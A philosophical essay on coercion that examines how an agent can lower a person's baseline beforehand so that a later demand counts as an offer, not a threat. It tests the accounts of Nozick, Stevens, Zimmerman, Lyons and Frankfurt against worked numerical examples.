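# Baseline manipulation: coercion by an agent that sets the options people choose among

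## Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Coercion is the use of force or threats to make people do something or keep them from doing it. It matters to philosophers and lawyers because it changes the moral and legal standing of what people do under it. A signature on a contract, a patient's consent to surgery and a theft are all judged differently if the person who signed, consented or stole was threatened with a gun. Some coercion works directly on the body, as when a guard drags a prisoner into a cell. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this physical coercion and distinguishes it from volitional coercion, in which the victim still acts, but does so to escape a harm that someone else has arranged.

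Under most definitions of volitional coercion, a proposal coerces only if it is a threat, and it is a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than some starting point. Philosophers call this starting point the baseline. Baseline manipulation means changing a person's situation in advance so that a later proposal counts as an offer.

### The robber and the employer

A robber tells a passer-by "your money or your life". An employer tells a stranger that a job is available at a certain wage. The first statement is clearly a threat and the second is not, but they have the same form. In each, one party (the proposer, P) announces that what P does will depend on what another party (the recipient, Q) does. The robber will shoot if and only if Q keeps the money, and the employer will pay if and only if Q does the work. Writers on coercion call any such statement a proposal, even when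 Q can hardly turn it down, as people can with proposals in the ordinary sense.

The wording alone does not distinguish threats from offers either. As Scott Anderson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drug company naming the price of a cure could also say "your money or your life". His own test adapts earlier work by Michael Gorr and Mitchell Berman. It splits a proposal into two halves, one for each thing Q might do, and compares the half whose outcome Q likes less with the baseline. For the robber, that half is "if you keep your money, I shoot". People who keep their money do not normally get shot, so this half puts Q below the baseline and the proposal is a threat. For the employer, it is "if you don't work for me, I don't pay you". Strangers do not normally pay people who do no work for them, so refusing leaves Q at the baseline and the proposal is an offer.

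A threat, then, is a proposal to make Q worse off than the baseline for not complying, and an offer is a proposal to make Q better off than the baseline for complying. A single proposal can do both. Steiner (1975), in *Individual Liberty*, coined the word "throffer" for the mixture, after puzzling over the line in *The Godfather* about an offer that a man can't refuse. If P promises Q a hundred pounds for killing someone and death for declining, P has made a throffer. On Steiner's scheme the three kinds look like this:

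| Proposal | If Q refuses | If Q complies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Below the baseline | Below the baseline, but better than refusing |
| Offer | At the baseline | Above the baseline |
| Throffer | Below the baseline | Above the baseline |

Anderson's test puts throffers among the threats, because the half that Q likes less lies below the baseline.

Steiner also saw that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer makes no difference to how strongly it influences someone. Suppose Q will end up at 0 after refusing and at 5 after complying, on some scale of how well Q's life goes. Q then has a reason worth 5 to comply. If the baseline is 8, P has threatened Q; if it is 3, P has made a throffer; if it is 0, P has made an offer. The baseline changes how the proposal is classified but not the options Q now faces, so a sensible Q will do the same thing in all three cases.

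### Nozick's conditions

The modern discussion starts from "Coercion", an article that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick took over a definition from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it against one counterexample after another. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, follows the repairs in order. In plain words, P coerces Q into not doing some action A when all of the following hold:

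1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that this is a threat.
2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially less attractive course for Q than it was before.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes doing A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
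7. The consequence would leave Q worse off, and would not merely rob A of its point.

In the robbery, A is the act of keeping the wallet. Nozick wrote the conditions for stopping someone from acting, but they also cover getting someone to act, since P can always attach the threat to not acting.

Several of the conditions rule out particular cases. The fifth rules out a case in which P threatens Q to keep Q still, and Q, who does not much mind the threat, stays still only to avoid upsetting P. The threat has led to the result P wanted, but not because Q wanted to avoid what P threatened. The seventh rules out the case of a man who tells a talkative companion that he will switch off his hearing aid at the next word. Switching it off would remove the point of talking but would not harm the talker, and Nozick did not think the threat coercive. The fourth requires coercion to succeed, so if Q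 defies the robber, the robber has only tried to coerce Q. Most later writers agree. Those who don't, such as Grant Lamond, tend to treat coercion as a technique that P uses, whether or not it works.

The third condition was the hardest to formulate. Hart and Honoré had required that P make the threat in order to stop Q from doing A. This is too strong, though the simplified list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps a version of it. In a counterexample from the handout *Coercion*, a robber has bet a friend that his victim will refuse to pay. He hopes to win the bet, so he does not want the victim to comply, but he fully intends to shoot if the victim refuses. A victim who hands over the money has still acted under coercion. The part of the requirement that still holds is that the robber made shooting the consequence of refusal partly because it makes refusal worse for the victim.

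That fact also separates threats from warnings. An employer might tell workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open, and has committed to closing only to deter them, the announcement is a threat. If a unionised factory would lose money and the employer would shut it in any case, and says so only to inform the workers, the announcement is a warning, even though the workers face the same prospect. In a harder case, the employer would close a unionised factory anyway but announces this to sway the vote. Nozick's condition concerns the reason for closing, not the reason for announcing it, so this too is a warning. By the same reasoning, a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to frighten him into working, is giving a warning, which seems right. The employer's case may be less clear, because the employer also stands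 to gain from the fear the announcement causes.

### Two meanings of "normal"

All of this depends on what counts as a threat, and so on the baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The word "expected" is ambiguous. A landlord who expects the rent on Friday may be predicting that the tenant will pay, or may mean that the tenant ought to. Later writers therefore distinguish two baselines. The expected baseline is what would normally happen to Q if P made no proposal. The moral baseline is what would happen to Q if P did what morality requires. In the robbery the two agree, because the pedestrian would normally keep both wallet and life, and morality requires the robber to take neither.

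The expected and moral baselines give different results in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day, in the passage Kiener quotes, the owner says, "Tomorrow I will not beat you if and only if you now do A". A baseline is a course of events, so what matters is what would happen the next morning, even if nobody is beating the slave as the owner speaks. On the expected baseline, the slave would be beaten. Refusing leaves him no worse off than usual and complying spares him, so the owner has made an offer. On the moral baseline, he would not be beaten (or, as Kiener adds, enslaved). Refusing leaves him worse off than that, so the owner has made a threat. Almost everyone who hears the story thinks that a slave who does A on these terms is coerced, which supports the moral baseline.

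Nozick's drug cases show that the moral baseline alone cannot always separate threats from offers. In the first, P is the usual supplier of Q, an addict. One day P refuses to take money and says he will supply the drugs if and only if Q beats up a certain person. In the second, the police have arrested Q's usual supplier that morning, and P, a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest, proposes the same exchange. Nozick held that the stranger makes only an offer. Q had no prospect of drugs that day, P owed him none, and refusing leaves Q where he would have been without the proposal. The usual supplier also makes an offer, since people do not normally get drugs for beating someone up, but he combines it with a threat to withhold drugs that Q could normally count on buying.

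In the first case, the supplier's proposal is a threat relative to the expected baseline. Morality does not require anyone to sell drugs to an addict, and may well forbid it, so relative to the moral baseline a refusal leaves Q no worse off. Nozick thus needed the moral baseline for the slave and the expected one for the addict. He proposed that where the two differ, the baseline to use is "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". By this rule both the owner and the supplier make threats, since the slave would rather have mornings without beatings, and the addict would rather have his ordinary purchase than the drug-free life that morality might recommend.

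The rule gives the answers Nozick wanted, but it is not clear why Q's preference should have this power. Michael Gorr argued that if preference decides when the baselines diverge, it should also decide when they agree, and he proposed an account in which it governs every case. But customers would like free electricity, and some workers would like to be paid for doing nothing. If those preferences set the baseline, a power company that cuts off people who don't pay is making threats, and so is a firm that sacks people who don't work. Gorr therefore limited which preferences count, so that a shopkeeper does not threaten anybody by failing to give the stock away. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee, Smith coerces Jones.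 Nozick's narrower rule avoids such results by letting Q choose between only two baselines, but it does not explain why preference should matter only when they diverge.

The expected baseline is also less definite than it looks. The handout *Coercion* raises the possibility that the supplier in the first drug case has only changed the terms of his offer. If a baker who has sold bread for ten lira for a year suddenly raises the price steeply, he is making his customers a bad offer, and maybe an unfair one, but surely not a threat. Whether the expected baseline gives this result depends on how one describes what normally happens. If the normal course is "Q gets bread for ten lira", a customer who refuses the new price ends up below the baseline. If it is "the baker sells at whatever price the baker sets", the customer doesn't. Both descriptions fit the past year equally well. Nozick's example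 of a drowning man has the same feature, since a boatman who demands money before helping is making a threat if boatmen routinely pull people out of the water and an offer if they routinely row past.

### Why the classification matters

Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer can change easily, yet the label affects both consent and blame. A patient's agreement to an operation does not authorise the surgeon if she agrees because someone has threatened to hurt her, but it does if she agrees because the operation will save her life, even though the second reason may be much stronger. People also blame a clerk less for opening the safe for a gunman than for a large bribe, even when the clerk could not bring himself to turn the bribe down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson makes this point against any theory that measures responsibility by the force of an inducement.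 He notes that fame, money and love have moved people to do dreadful things, and that few would excuse them on that ground. Someone who wants to excuse the first clerk and not the second needs a difference other than the strength of the inducement, and the line between threats and offers looks like the obvious candidate.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer also bears on whether it is wrong, since threats normally require a justification and offers normally do not. But a threat can be justified. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I'll shoot" may be doing exactly what she should. A threat also does not always excuse the person who gives in to it. Kiener imagines someone who will have his window smashed unless he kills a third person. The threat wrongs him, but it would be no defence to the killing. For reasons like these, Berman denied that one concept of coercion could serve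 for wrongful interference, blame and consent. Some philosophers think that some offers coerce, but the majority view since Nozick has been that only threats do. On that view, P has a strong interest in whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer.

Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls accounts in Nozick's line "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the proposal changes Q's situation from what it was before. Nozick's seven conditions don't include how Q came to be in that earlier situation. Nozick did specify, however, that the stranger in the second drug case had nothing to do with the arrest. If the stranger had tipped off the police the night before, the addict would have been in the same situation that morning and heard the same proposal. This raises the question of what follows if P can choose the baseline.

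## How an agent can turn a threat into an offer by worsening the starting point

Suppose Q is a farmer who depends on piped water, and we score how well Q's life is going. With the water running, Q is at 10. P, a neighbour, wants Q to do a task that would lower Q's score by 4, such as bringing in P's harvest while Q's own crop waits. P could say, "Do the task or I'll cut your pipe." Q would then either do the task, keep the water and end up at 6, or refuse, lose the water and fall to 2. Both outcomes are below 10, so P has threatened Q.

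P could also cut the pipe first and say nothing. Q falls to 2. A week later, P comes by and proposes to mend the pipe if Q does the task. Accepting would bring Q to 6 and refusing would leave Q at 2, as before, so Q has the same reason to comply, a difference of 4. But if P had not come by, Q could have expected another day at 2. Compared with that, Q would be no worse off refusing and better off accepting, so by the expected baseline P has made an offer, and Q may even be grateful for it.

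This is baseline manipulation. P first lowers what Q can expect if P makes no proposal, then makes a proposal that improves on the lowered level but gives Q the same choice as a direct threat. In one way this is harder on Q than the threat, because a successful threat leaves the pipe intact, whereas here Q has gone a week without water before P names the task. It also has a drawback for P, who has to do the damage before knowing whether Q will agree, but it lets P avoid making an explicit threat.

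### Three ways to lower the starting point

Cutting someone's pipe is wrong whatever P says afterwards, so the example doesn't show whether the proposal adds to the wrong. Versions with a more innocent first step make this easier to judge.

The cut pipe is a case of *wrongful worsening*. In *permissible worsening*, Q buys water from a landowner upstream. P buys the landowner's whole supply at a fair price, which violates nobody's rights, and Q again falls to 2. P then proposes to sell Q water at the old price if Q also does the task. In *created dependence*, Q starts with a well. P pipes in better water for free, and Q rises to 12. Q stops looking after the well, which silts up until it could support Q only at 2. P then ends the free supply and proposes to resume it if Q does the task.

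| Version | Q at the start | What P does first | Q before the proposal | If Q does the task | If Q refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful worsening | 10 | Cuts Q's pipe | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Permissible worsening | 10 | Buys up the only other supply | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Created dependence | 10 | Gives Q 12 free until the well fails, then stops | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The literature includes cases closely related to permissible worsening. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) describes a speculator who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then sells some to an infected patient at an outrageous price. Zimmerman's later paper, *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, describes a factory owner on an island who guesses that a stranded worker will try to build a boat. The owner quickly acquires all the unclaimed boat-building material, so that the worker has to take a job in the factory.

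In created dependence, whether P makes a threat or an offer depends largely on timing. Suppose P announces the end of the free water and the terms for getting more at the same time. Until then, Q could expect to be at 12 tomorrow. Refusing would take Q from 12 to 2, so P has made a threat, much as the addict's regular supplier did in Nozick's example. If P instead shuts off the water and returns a week later with the same terms, Q can by then expect only 2, so P has made an offer.

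### Stevens's two highwaymen

An argument in Stevens's *Coercive Offers* (1988) centres on the same manoeuvre, with a gun in place of a pipe. One highwayman points a gun at a traveller's head and says "your money or your life", and the traveller pays. Another points a gun at a traveller's head and says he is going to kill her. Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he too says "your money or your life", and she pays.

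To classify the two proposals, Stevens first corrected Steiner's scheme, which measures complying and refusing against the same baseline. If P offers Q a handful of beans for her cow, Q will probably do better by refusing. That does not fit Steiner's pattern for an offer, but it is still an offer, just a poor one. Stevens thought that the single baseline was the trouble. A proposal changes how attractive each of Q's two actions is, so one has to know what each would have been worth without it. That makes four values:

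| | With P's proposal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Q does what P wants | a | c |
| Q does not | b | d |

P makes an offer if the proposal raises the value of one action and leaves the value of the other unchanged (a > c and b = d, or b > d and a = c). P makes a threat if the proposal lowers the value of one action and leaves the value of the other unchanged (c > a and b = d, or d > b and a = c). If the proposal raises one value and lowers the other, P makes a throffer.

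The farmer's numbers give the expected result. Under the direct threat, doing the task leaves Q at 6 with or without the proposal, since Q could have brought in P's harvest unasked. The proposal lowers the value of refusing from 10 to 2, so it is a threat. Once P has cut the pipe, refusing is worth 2 with or without the proposal. Without the proposal, doing the task would leave Q with neither water nor payment, at 2 − 4 = −2. The proposal raises that value to 6, so it is an offer.

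For the highwaymen, the outcomes with the proposal are identical. Only what would have happened without it differs:

| | With the proposal | Without it, first highwayman | Without it, second highwayman |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps her money | Killed | Lives | Killed |
| She hands it over | Lives | Lives | Killed |

The first highwayman therefore makes a threat and the second makes an offer. Stevens adds that the second traveller would welcome the proposal, and that it gives her two options when she had thought she had only one.

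None of this seems to excuse the second man. Stevens imagines him pleading that he only made an offer, which gave the traveller an extra alternative, and so has nothing to justify. The plea fails because his offer only replaced a worse announcement of his own. Stevens argues that coercion calls for justification, so if threats could coerce and offers could not, two proposals that differed only in that one was a threat and the other an offer would differ morally. The case of the highwaymen suggests that they don't. Stevens concludes that threats are coercive if and only if offers are, and since everyone agrees that some threats coerce, some offers must coerce too.

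Stevens argues that threats usually seem worse than offers because what a threatener will do if Q refuses is usually wrong, whereas what an offerer will do, such as not paying someone who hasn't worked, usually isn't. On this view, the moral difference comes from the acts P proposes, not from whether the proposal is a threat or an offer.

The claim that two otherwise identical proposals never differ morally is probably too general. Suppose one employer offers a job to someone with no income, and a second tells a woman living on a private income that he will have it stopped unless she takes his job. Both employers want labour, and both present a choice between working and having nothing, but only the second is responsible for the fact that refusing means having nothing. The two highwaymen are morally alike because each created the danger. That is enough for Stevens's main conclusion, since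 a single coercive offer refutes the claim that only threats coerce, but it doesn't establish which other offers coerce.

His four values also depend on what Q expects. Stevens notes that if Q already believes P will kill her whatever she does, even a proposal that P means as a threat is a very welcome offer to her. So the second highwayman need not have intended to kill anybody before he asked for money. If he can make the traveller believe he already intends to kill her, he has lowered her baseline, and a convincing lie takes much less effort than sabotaging a water supply.

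### Liberties sold back one at a time

A government can do the same thing to a whole population. In *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, Lyons (1975) considered a dictator who wants his subjects to carry out a series of disagreeable tasks. As Zimmerman retells the case, the dictator takes away all their civil rights and liberties to gain leverage, then gradually returns them as privileges, each on condition that his subjects do something for him. Each proposal is an offer as long as the task is less disagreeable than going without the liberty.

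With numbers like the farmer's, the subjects start at 10 and fall to 2 when the dictator takes away their liberties. He then returns the liberties in four instalments worth 2 each, and each instalment requires a task that lowers their total by 1. They rise to 3, then 4, 5 and 6. None of his proposals would make them worse off than they were just before he made it. Yet they finish at 6, the same level they would have reached if he had threatened once to abolish their liberties and they had done all four tasks to keep them.

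Lyons also described a debtor who has owed Q money for so long that Q has given up hope of being repaid. When Q pleads one last time, the debtor proposes to pay if Q performs an unpleasant task. The debtor has taken nothing from Q since the loan, but by not paying, he has lowered Q's expectations, so he can now present repayment as a benefit.

The dictator eventually gives everything back, but P can do better by returning only part of what it takes. Suppose P maintains the canal that feeds Q's fields. Each year P lets the canal silt up, which leaves Q worse off by 3, and then offers to dredge part of it for a fee. After paying the fee, Q is better off by 2 than with the silted canal.

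| Year | Q at the start | After the canal silts up | After accepting P's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Someone who examined only P's proposals would see five offers, each of which left Q better off by 2. But Q has gone from 10 to 5. If Q had refused every offer, the canal would have left Q 15 worse off, at −5. P spread this choice over five years as a series of offers, but if P had told Q in the first year to choose between ending at 5 and ending at −5, people would have called it a threat.

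### The argument and its premises

These cases put pressure on a set of claims that look harmless one by one:

1. Only threats coerce.
2. A threat leaves Q below the baseline.
3. The baseline is what Q could expect without the proposal.
4. P can lower what Q expects beforehand, without proposing anything.
5. So P can impose the same choice as a threat would, without coercing Q.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the first four claims.

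Stevens and Zimmerman both reject (1). Zimmerman counts an offer as coercive if P is preventing Q from having something better. Anyone who rejects (1) needs a test that separates coercive offers from other offers. Without one, a generous salary or a large bribe might count as coercion.

The phrase "welcome threats" in Lyons's title suggests a way to deny (2). He thought people make practical mistakes when they believe that no threat can leave Q better off. Campaigners for a minimum wage, for example, may reason that a farm corporation's offer cannot make its labourers better off because the corporation coerces them. If the growers then buy machines instead of paying more, the labourers may lose even the bad jobs they had. But if a threat can improve Q's position, something other than Q's gains and losses has to make it a threat. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the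 Coercer* lists some candidates for a gunman, including the kind of power he has, the damage he can do and how likely he is to carry out the threat. Doctors and employers also have power over people, so anyone defending a theory of this kind has to explain which powers matter.

Claim (3) may look like the easiest one to give up, but replacing it takes more than measuring from where Q stood before P interfered. Suppose a drought takes Q from 10 to 2, and a stranger offers to bring water in return for the task. Q will end at 6 by accepting or 2 by refusing. Both are below 10, so a baseline fixed at last year's level would make the stranger's offer a threat. The baseline has to exclude P's influence but include the weather's, which means working out how things would have gone without P. The alternative is to ask what P owes Q, which means settling their rights before deciding whether P has coerced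 anyone.

Stevens objected to considering what P ought to do when distinguishing threats from offers. People call blackmail a threat whether the blackmailer would tell the newspapers about an affair, which Stevens supposes he should not do, or tell the police that the victim tried to pervert the course of justice, which an honest citizen should do. The classification stays the same even though the blackmailer's duty differs. This is a fair point against using duty alone to sort threats from offers, but duty may still matter when P has arranged the starting point.

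P can clearly cut a pipe in silence, so resisting (4) means denying that the cut and the proposal are separate acts. If P cut the pipe in order to sell the repair, perhaps P started making a threat on the first day and finished a week later. This is plausible for the dictator and the second highwayman, but it makes coercion depend on P's plans. On this view, a neighbour who cut the pipe by accident and only afterwards saw an opportunity would not be coercing Q, despite offering Q the same choice in the same words. Nor is it clear that P has to finish the threat at all. Lyons's own formula required P to propose the exchange, but he noted in a footnote that P could instead make Q need something and wait for Q to come begging. He called this "hyper-coercive", even though Q supplies the terms and P proposes nothing.

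One might also try to keep all four claims by denying that manipulators only make offers, but this reply doesn't cover every case. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with Zimmerman's article, suggests that when people cannot refuse an offer, the reason may often be a tacit threat. The dictator's subjects know that he can take their liberties away again, and a neighbour who has cut one pipe can cut another. Fear of what P will do next may well be part of why Q agrees. But once P has bought up the only other water supply, P may have nothing further to do to Q and no wish to do it. If Q refuses, Q stays at 2, and Q knows that nothing else will happen.

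### Does the wrong lie wholly in the first step?

Some philosophers would accept (5). They can add that P still did something seriously wrong, only earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this about Zimmerman's cases. If P has left Q with no better option than a bad offer, any coercion lies in how P brought that about. The offer itself may be exploitative, in that P uses a strong bargaining position to take most of the gain, but it doesn't coerce. The disagreement over coercive offers would then be largely verbal.

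This separate-wrongs reply explains much of what is wrong in the cut pipe case. P damaged Q's property, owes Q a repair and perhaps compensation, and may deserve punishment, all of which would be true even if P had never made a proposal. If the terms are also unfair, that is a second wrong. Zimmerman himself counts two wrongs when an employer kidnaps a worker and then offers him a miserable wage. He writes that the employer wrongs the worker once by making him dependent and again by exploiting him.

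But the two wrongs don't seem to account for everything. Suppose that after P has cut the pipe, a travelling plumber who has never met P offers to mend it if Q brings in the plumber's harvest. The plumber asks for as much work as P does, and Q needs the repair just as badly, yet Q's promise to the plumber looks binding while a promise to P on those terms does not. The pipe was cut in both cases, so the cutting alone can't explain the difference. Similarly, if a court decided that the second highwayman's only offence was his announcement, it would punish him for terrifying the traveller but let him keep her money as payment for a service she had chosen to buy.

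A defender can answer that P was selling Q a repair that P already owed. That explains well why the promise doesn't bind, but the defender is now comparing P's proposal with what P owes, and by that comparison refusing leaves Q worse off than Q ought to be. This in effect replaces (3) with the moral baseline, on which P made a threat after all.

The reply is weaker in cases of permissible worsening. P bought water from a willing seller at a fair price. If all the wrong lies in the first step, and that step was permissible, P has done no wrong. One can accept this and call it hard bargaining. One can say that the later terms are exploitative, but then at least part of the wrong lies in the second step, and P's terms might be quite moderate. Or one can say that buying the water was wrong because P did it to gain power over Q. That may be the most natural response, but it makes the wrongness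 of the purchase depend on the proposal P meant to follow it with, so the two steps are no longer separate.

A better defence of the reply starts from direct threats. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) discusses a coach who threatens to make players run laps if they turn up late for practice. The threat is permissible, seemingly because making them run laps is permissible. By the same reasoning, if P may buy up the water, P may also threaten to buy it unless Q does the task. P would then gain no moral permission by buying the water first, and there would be no manipulation to worry about.

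But a permissible threat is still a threat. If P announces the plan before buying, Q can still expect to stay at 10, so P coerces Q, even if P is entitled to. If P buys first, then by (1) to (3) P doesn't coerce Q. P can still choose whether the deal counts as coerced, which matters wherever the validity of Q's agreement depends on it. The principle behind the defence is also doubtful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some blackmail seems wrong even though carrying out the threat would be right.

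The reply gets more support from a pair of cases that an editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* put to Zimmerman. In both, Q needs a car to earn a living. In one, Q has scrimped to buy the car, and P steals it and then offers it back in return for a moderately disagreeable task. In the other, Q stole the car from P, who has many. Years later P finds it, takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thought the first offer clearly coercive and was unsure about the second. Many people will probably share his doubt, which suggests that it matters whether P was within his rights when he took the car. Still, doubts about the car may not carry over to the water, because Q had no right to the stolen car, whereas the farmer was free to go on buying water from anyone willing to sell it.

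The reply is even weaker in cases of created dependence, because P's first step was a gift. While the free water lasted, Q was at 12 rather than 10. P never promised to keep supplying it, and Q was the one who neglected the well. If P encouraged Q to rely on the supply, or knew the well would fail and kept quiet, that may have been wrong. If P did neither, no single step looks wrong. Yet Q must now choose between 8 and 2, and would still have a working well and be at 10 if P had never supplied any water.

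## Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing

Since P can lower what Q expects, one remedy is to remove P's influence from the baseline. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a version of this in "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973), where he replied to Nozick. His example was a merchant who raises his prices. The new price leaves customers worse off than in the normal course of events, yet the merchant is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt therefore compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, calls this the subtraction baseline.

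### Removing only the present proposal

The merchant intervenes by handing over bread, so if he did nothing, the customer would have none, regardless of the price she used to pay. Under his proposal, she gets bread that she values more than the money if she pays, and she is no worse off than if he had done nothing if she refuses. His proposal is therefore an offer, however one describes what normally happens. Stevens preferred this result to that of his own four-value test, which classifies any monopolist's price rise as a throffer.

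The test does less well when P proposes to withhold something. For example, a parent tells a child that there will be no pocket money if the misbehaviour continues. The intervention here is paying the money. Without it the child would get nothing, so the test counts the parent's proposal as an offer. Stevens objects that the parent is threatening to take a benefit away. He finds the opposite mistake when a magistrate proposes not to fine an offender who pleads guilty. Without the magistrate's intervention there would be no fine, so the test counts the proposal to let the offender off as a threat.

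Frankfurt had an answer for withheld benefits. Refusing to help Q amounts to a threat, he thought, when P has Q "in his power", which requires three things:

1. Q cannot readily get the benefit from anyone else.
2. Q needs it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, or to escape a condition Q finds undesirable.
3. P exploits this by asking an unfair or improper price.

The handout illustrates the dependency condition with a traveller whose seven-league boots carry him miles in a single step. A robber who says "your money or your life" has no power over him, so the robber makes at most an ineffective threat. An addict who badly needs a drug and can buy it from only one supplier has no such escape. If the supplier asks him to beat somebody up for the drug, the supplier threatens him, although a merchant who raises the price of ordinary goods does not threaten his customers.

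Stevens accepted the dependency condition but not the other two. Suppose P owes Q a million dollars and will pay only if Q does some improper favour. P is threatening not to pay, even if Q is comfortable without the money. An employer who tells an embezzler that she will lose her job unless she stops stealing is also making a threat, even though the demand isn't unfair.

A more basic problem in the farmer's case is that the bare test removes P's proposal but leaves the pipe cut. P has cut the pipe and now proposes to mend it in return for the task. The intervention is the repair, and without it Q would stay at 2, so the test classes the proposal as an offer, just as the expected baseline did.

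Frankfurt's three conditions correct the verdict in this case. If nobody else can mend the pipe, Q depends on P and needs the water, and a harvest is surely an improper price for a repair that P owes. The case is harder when P worsens Q's situation by permissible means. P makes Q dependent by buying up the only other water supply, but the conditions don't distinguish between dependence that P caused and dependence that already existed. A landowner who had always owned all the water in the valley, and who asked Q for the same task on the same terms, would satisfy them to the same degree, so either both proposals are threats or neither is. One could say that P's price is unfair because P created the need, but then fairness, rather than the baseline, would separate threats from offers, and we would need a theory of fairness.

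A moderate price may even count in P's favour. Frankfurt describes a judge who will send a convicted thief to prison for ten years unless the thief pays a fifty-dollar fine. The judge threatens prison, but he also offers a benefit, because he could fairly have asked for much more. By the same reasoning, P looks generous if he gains a monopoly on the water and then charges less than people would pay.

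Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer mattered less to Frankfurt than to Nozick. Frankfurt held that a threat coerces only when it moves its victim by a desire that the victim cannot control and would rather not act on. On this view, a man who takes the right fork to escape an avalanche acts just as freely whether the danger is natural or comes from someone who has threatened to start one. But anyone who thinks that threats undermine consent in a way that offers do not has a reason to consider what happened before the latest proposal.

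### Removing everything the proposer has done

The obvious extension is to compare Q's options with how Q would fare if P had never acted on Q's situation, which we can call the absence baseline. In wrongful worsening the pipe would be intact, and in permissible worsening the landowner upstream would still be selling water, so Q would be at 10 in both cases. In created dependence, Q would have kept looking after the well and would also be at 10, rather than the 12 Q had while the free water lasted. P now leaves Q a choice between 6 and 2 in the two worsening cases, and between 8 and 2 in created dependence. All of these are below 10, so by this baseline P has made a threat in all three cases.

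Stevens's second highwayman also makes the traveller worse off by this comparison, since she would have kept both her money and her life if he had never met her. This is true even though he announced the killing first and the price later, because in a world where he did nothing he would not have made the announcement either.

The absence baseline also explains why a promise to the travelling plumber seemed to bind Q when a promise to P did not. Without the plumber, Q would still have a broken pipe and be at 2, so the plumber has made an offer. Without P, however, Q would be at 10. Even if the two use the same words and ask for the same work, their proposals differ because P contributed to Q's need and the plumber did not. A stranger who brings water in a drought also makes an offer, which a baseline fixed at last year's level failed to recognize.

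The test also doesn't depend on P's plans. If P cut the pipe by accident and saw the opportunity a week later, Q would still have been at 10 without P. This seems an advantage over treating the cut and the proposal as a single threat.

### How much to remove

The absence baseline has been easy to apply so far because P entered Q's life on a definite day and did one thing. Most people who make proposals to each other have a longer history. Suppose P pulled Q out of a river thirty years ago, and today holds him up at gunpoint. If P had never acted on Q's situation, Q would have drowned. Compared with drowning, Q is far better off if he hands over his wallet and no worse off if he is shot, at least if one ignores the thirty years he has enjoyed. A strict absence baseline therefore classifies the robbery as an offer.

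One could remove only what P has done since some date, but the result then depends on the date chosen. In created dependence, removing what P has done since this morning leaves Q at 2. Removing what P has done since just before the deliveries stopped leaves Q at 12, and removing everything since the first delivery leaves Q at 10. P can also choose when to act, so any fixed period gives P a reason to wait until its earlier actions fall outside that period.

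Another repair would remove the harm P has done from the baseline and keep the good. This works for the robber, because the rescue stays in the baseline, but it is hard to apply to the free water, which was a benefit at one time and a harm at another. If the water counts as a benefit, the baseline is 12, and P makes a threat by asking any payment for something P used to give away, even from somebody whose well still works. If it counts as a harm, because it led Q to neglect the well, the baseline is 10.

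Past benefits raise a further problem even without a rescue. Suppose Q farmed dry land at 3 until P dug a canal and brought Q up to 10. P now says, "Do the task or I'll close the canal." Closing it would return Q to 3, which is where Q would have been without P, so by the absence baseline P has made an offer. By the expected baseline P has made a clear threat. The absence baseline lets P make demands in return for continuing any benefit P has ever given Q, and counts those demands as offers. Some people will accept this, on the principle that whoever gives may stop giving, but the principle covers many relationships. An employer who hired Q years ago, when nobody else would have, could demand almost anything for letting Q stay, and the demand would still count as an offer.

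This baseline also makes the result depend on how a debt arose, which did not seem to matter in Stevens's case. If Q lent P a million dollars, then without P the money would still be in Q's account. Refusing to repay leaves Q worse off than that, so P's proposal to pay in return for a favour counts as a threat. If P owes the million because of a binding promise to give it to Q, then Q would not have been owed anything without P, and the same proposal counts as an offer.

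The test also finds threats where few people would see any wrongdoing. Suppose a baker opens in a small town where an older bakery's customers are at 10. Her bread is better and cheaper, so the customers rise to 11 and the older bakery closes. Some years later she raises her prices, which leaves customers at 9 if they buy and at 5 if they go without bread. If she had never come, the older bakery would probably still be open and they would be at 10. By this test she has made a threat, although all she has done is raise her prices, and Frankfurt began from the conviction that a merchant who does that is only making a poorer offer. The numbers follow the same pattern as in created dependence. Anyone who thinks that the supplier of free water coerces the farmer must either find a difference between the supplier and the baker or accept that a seller who succeeds in a small market can make a threat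 just by raising her prices.

This baseline also depends on what other people would have done. Suppose that if P had not cut the pipe on Monday, another neighbour, R, would have cut it on Tuesday. Q would then still be at 2 without P, so P's conditional proposal to repair the pipe counts as an offer. A slave owner could likewise argue that another owner would have bought the slave and beaten him just as often. Two neighbours who wanted Q's labour could even arrange this result by each agreeing to do the damage if the other did not.

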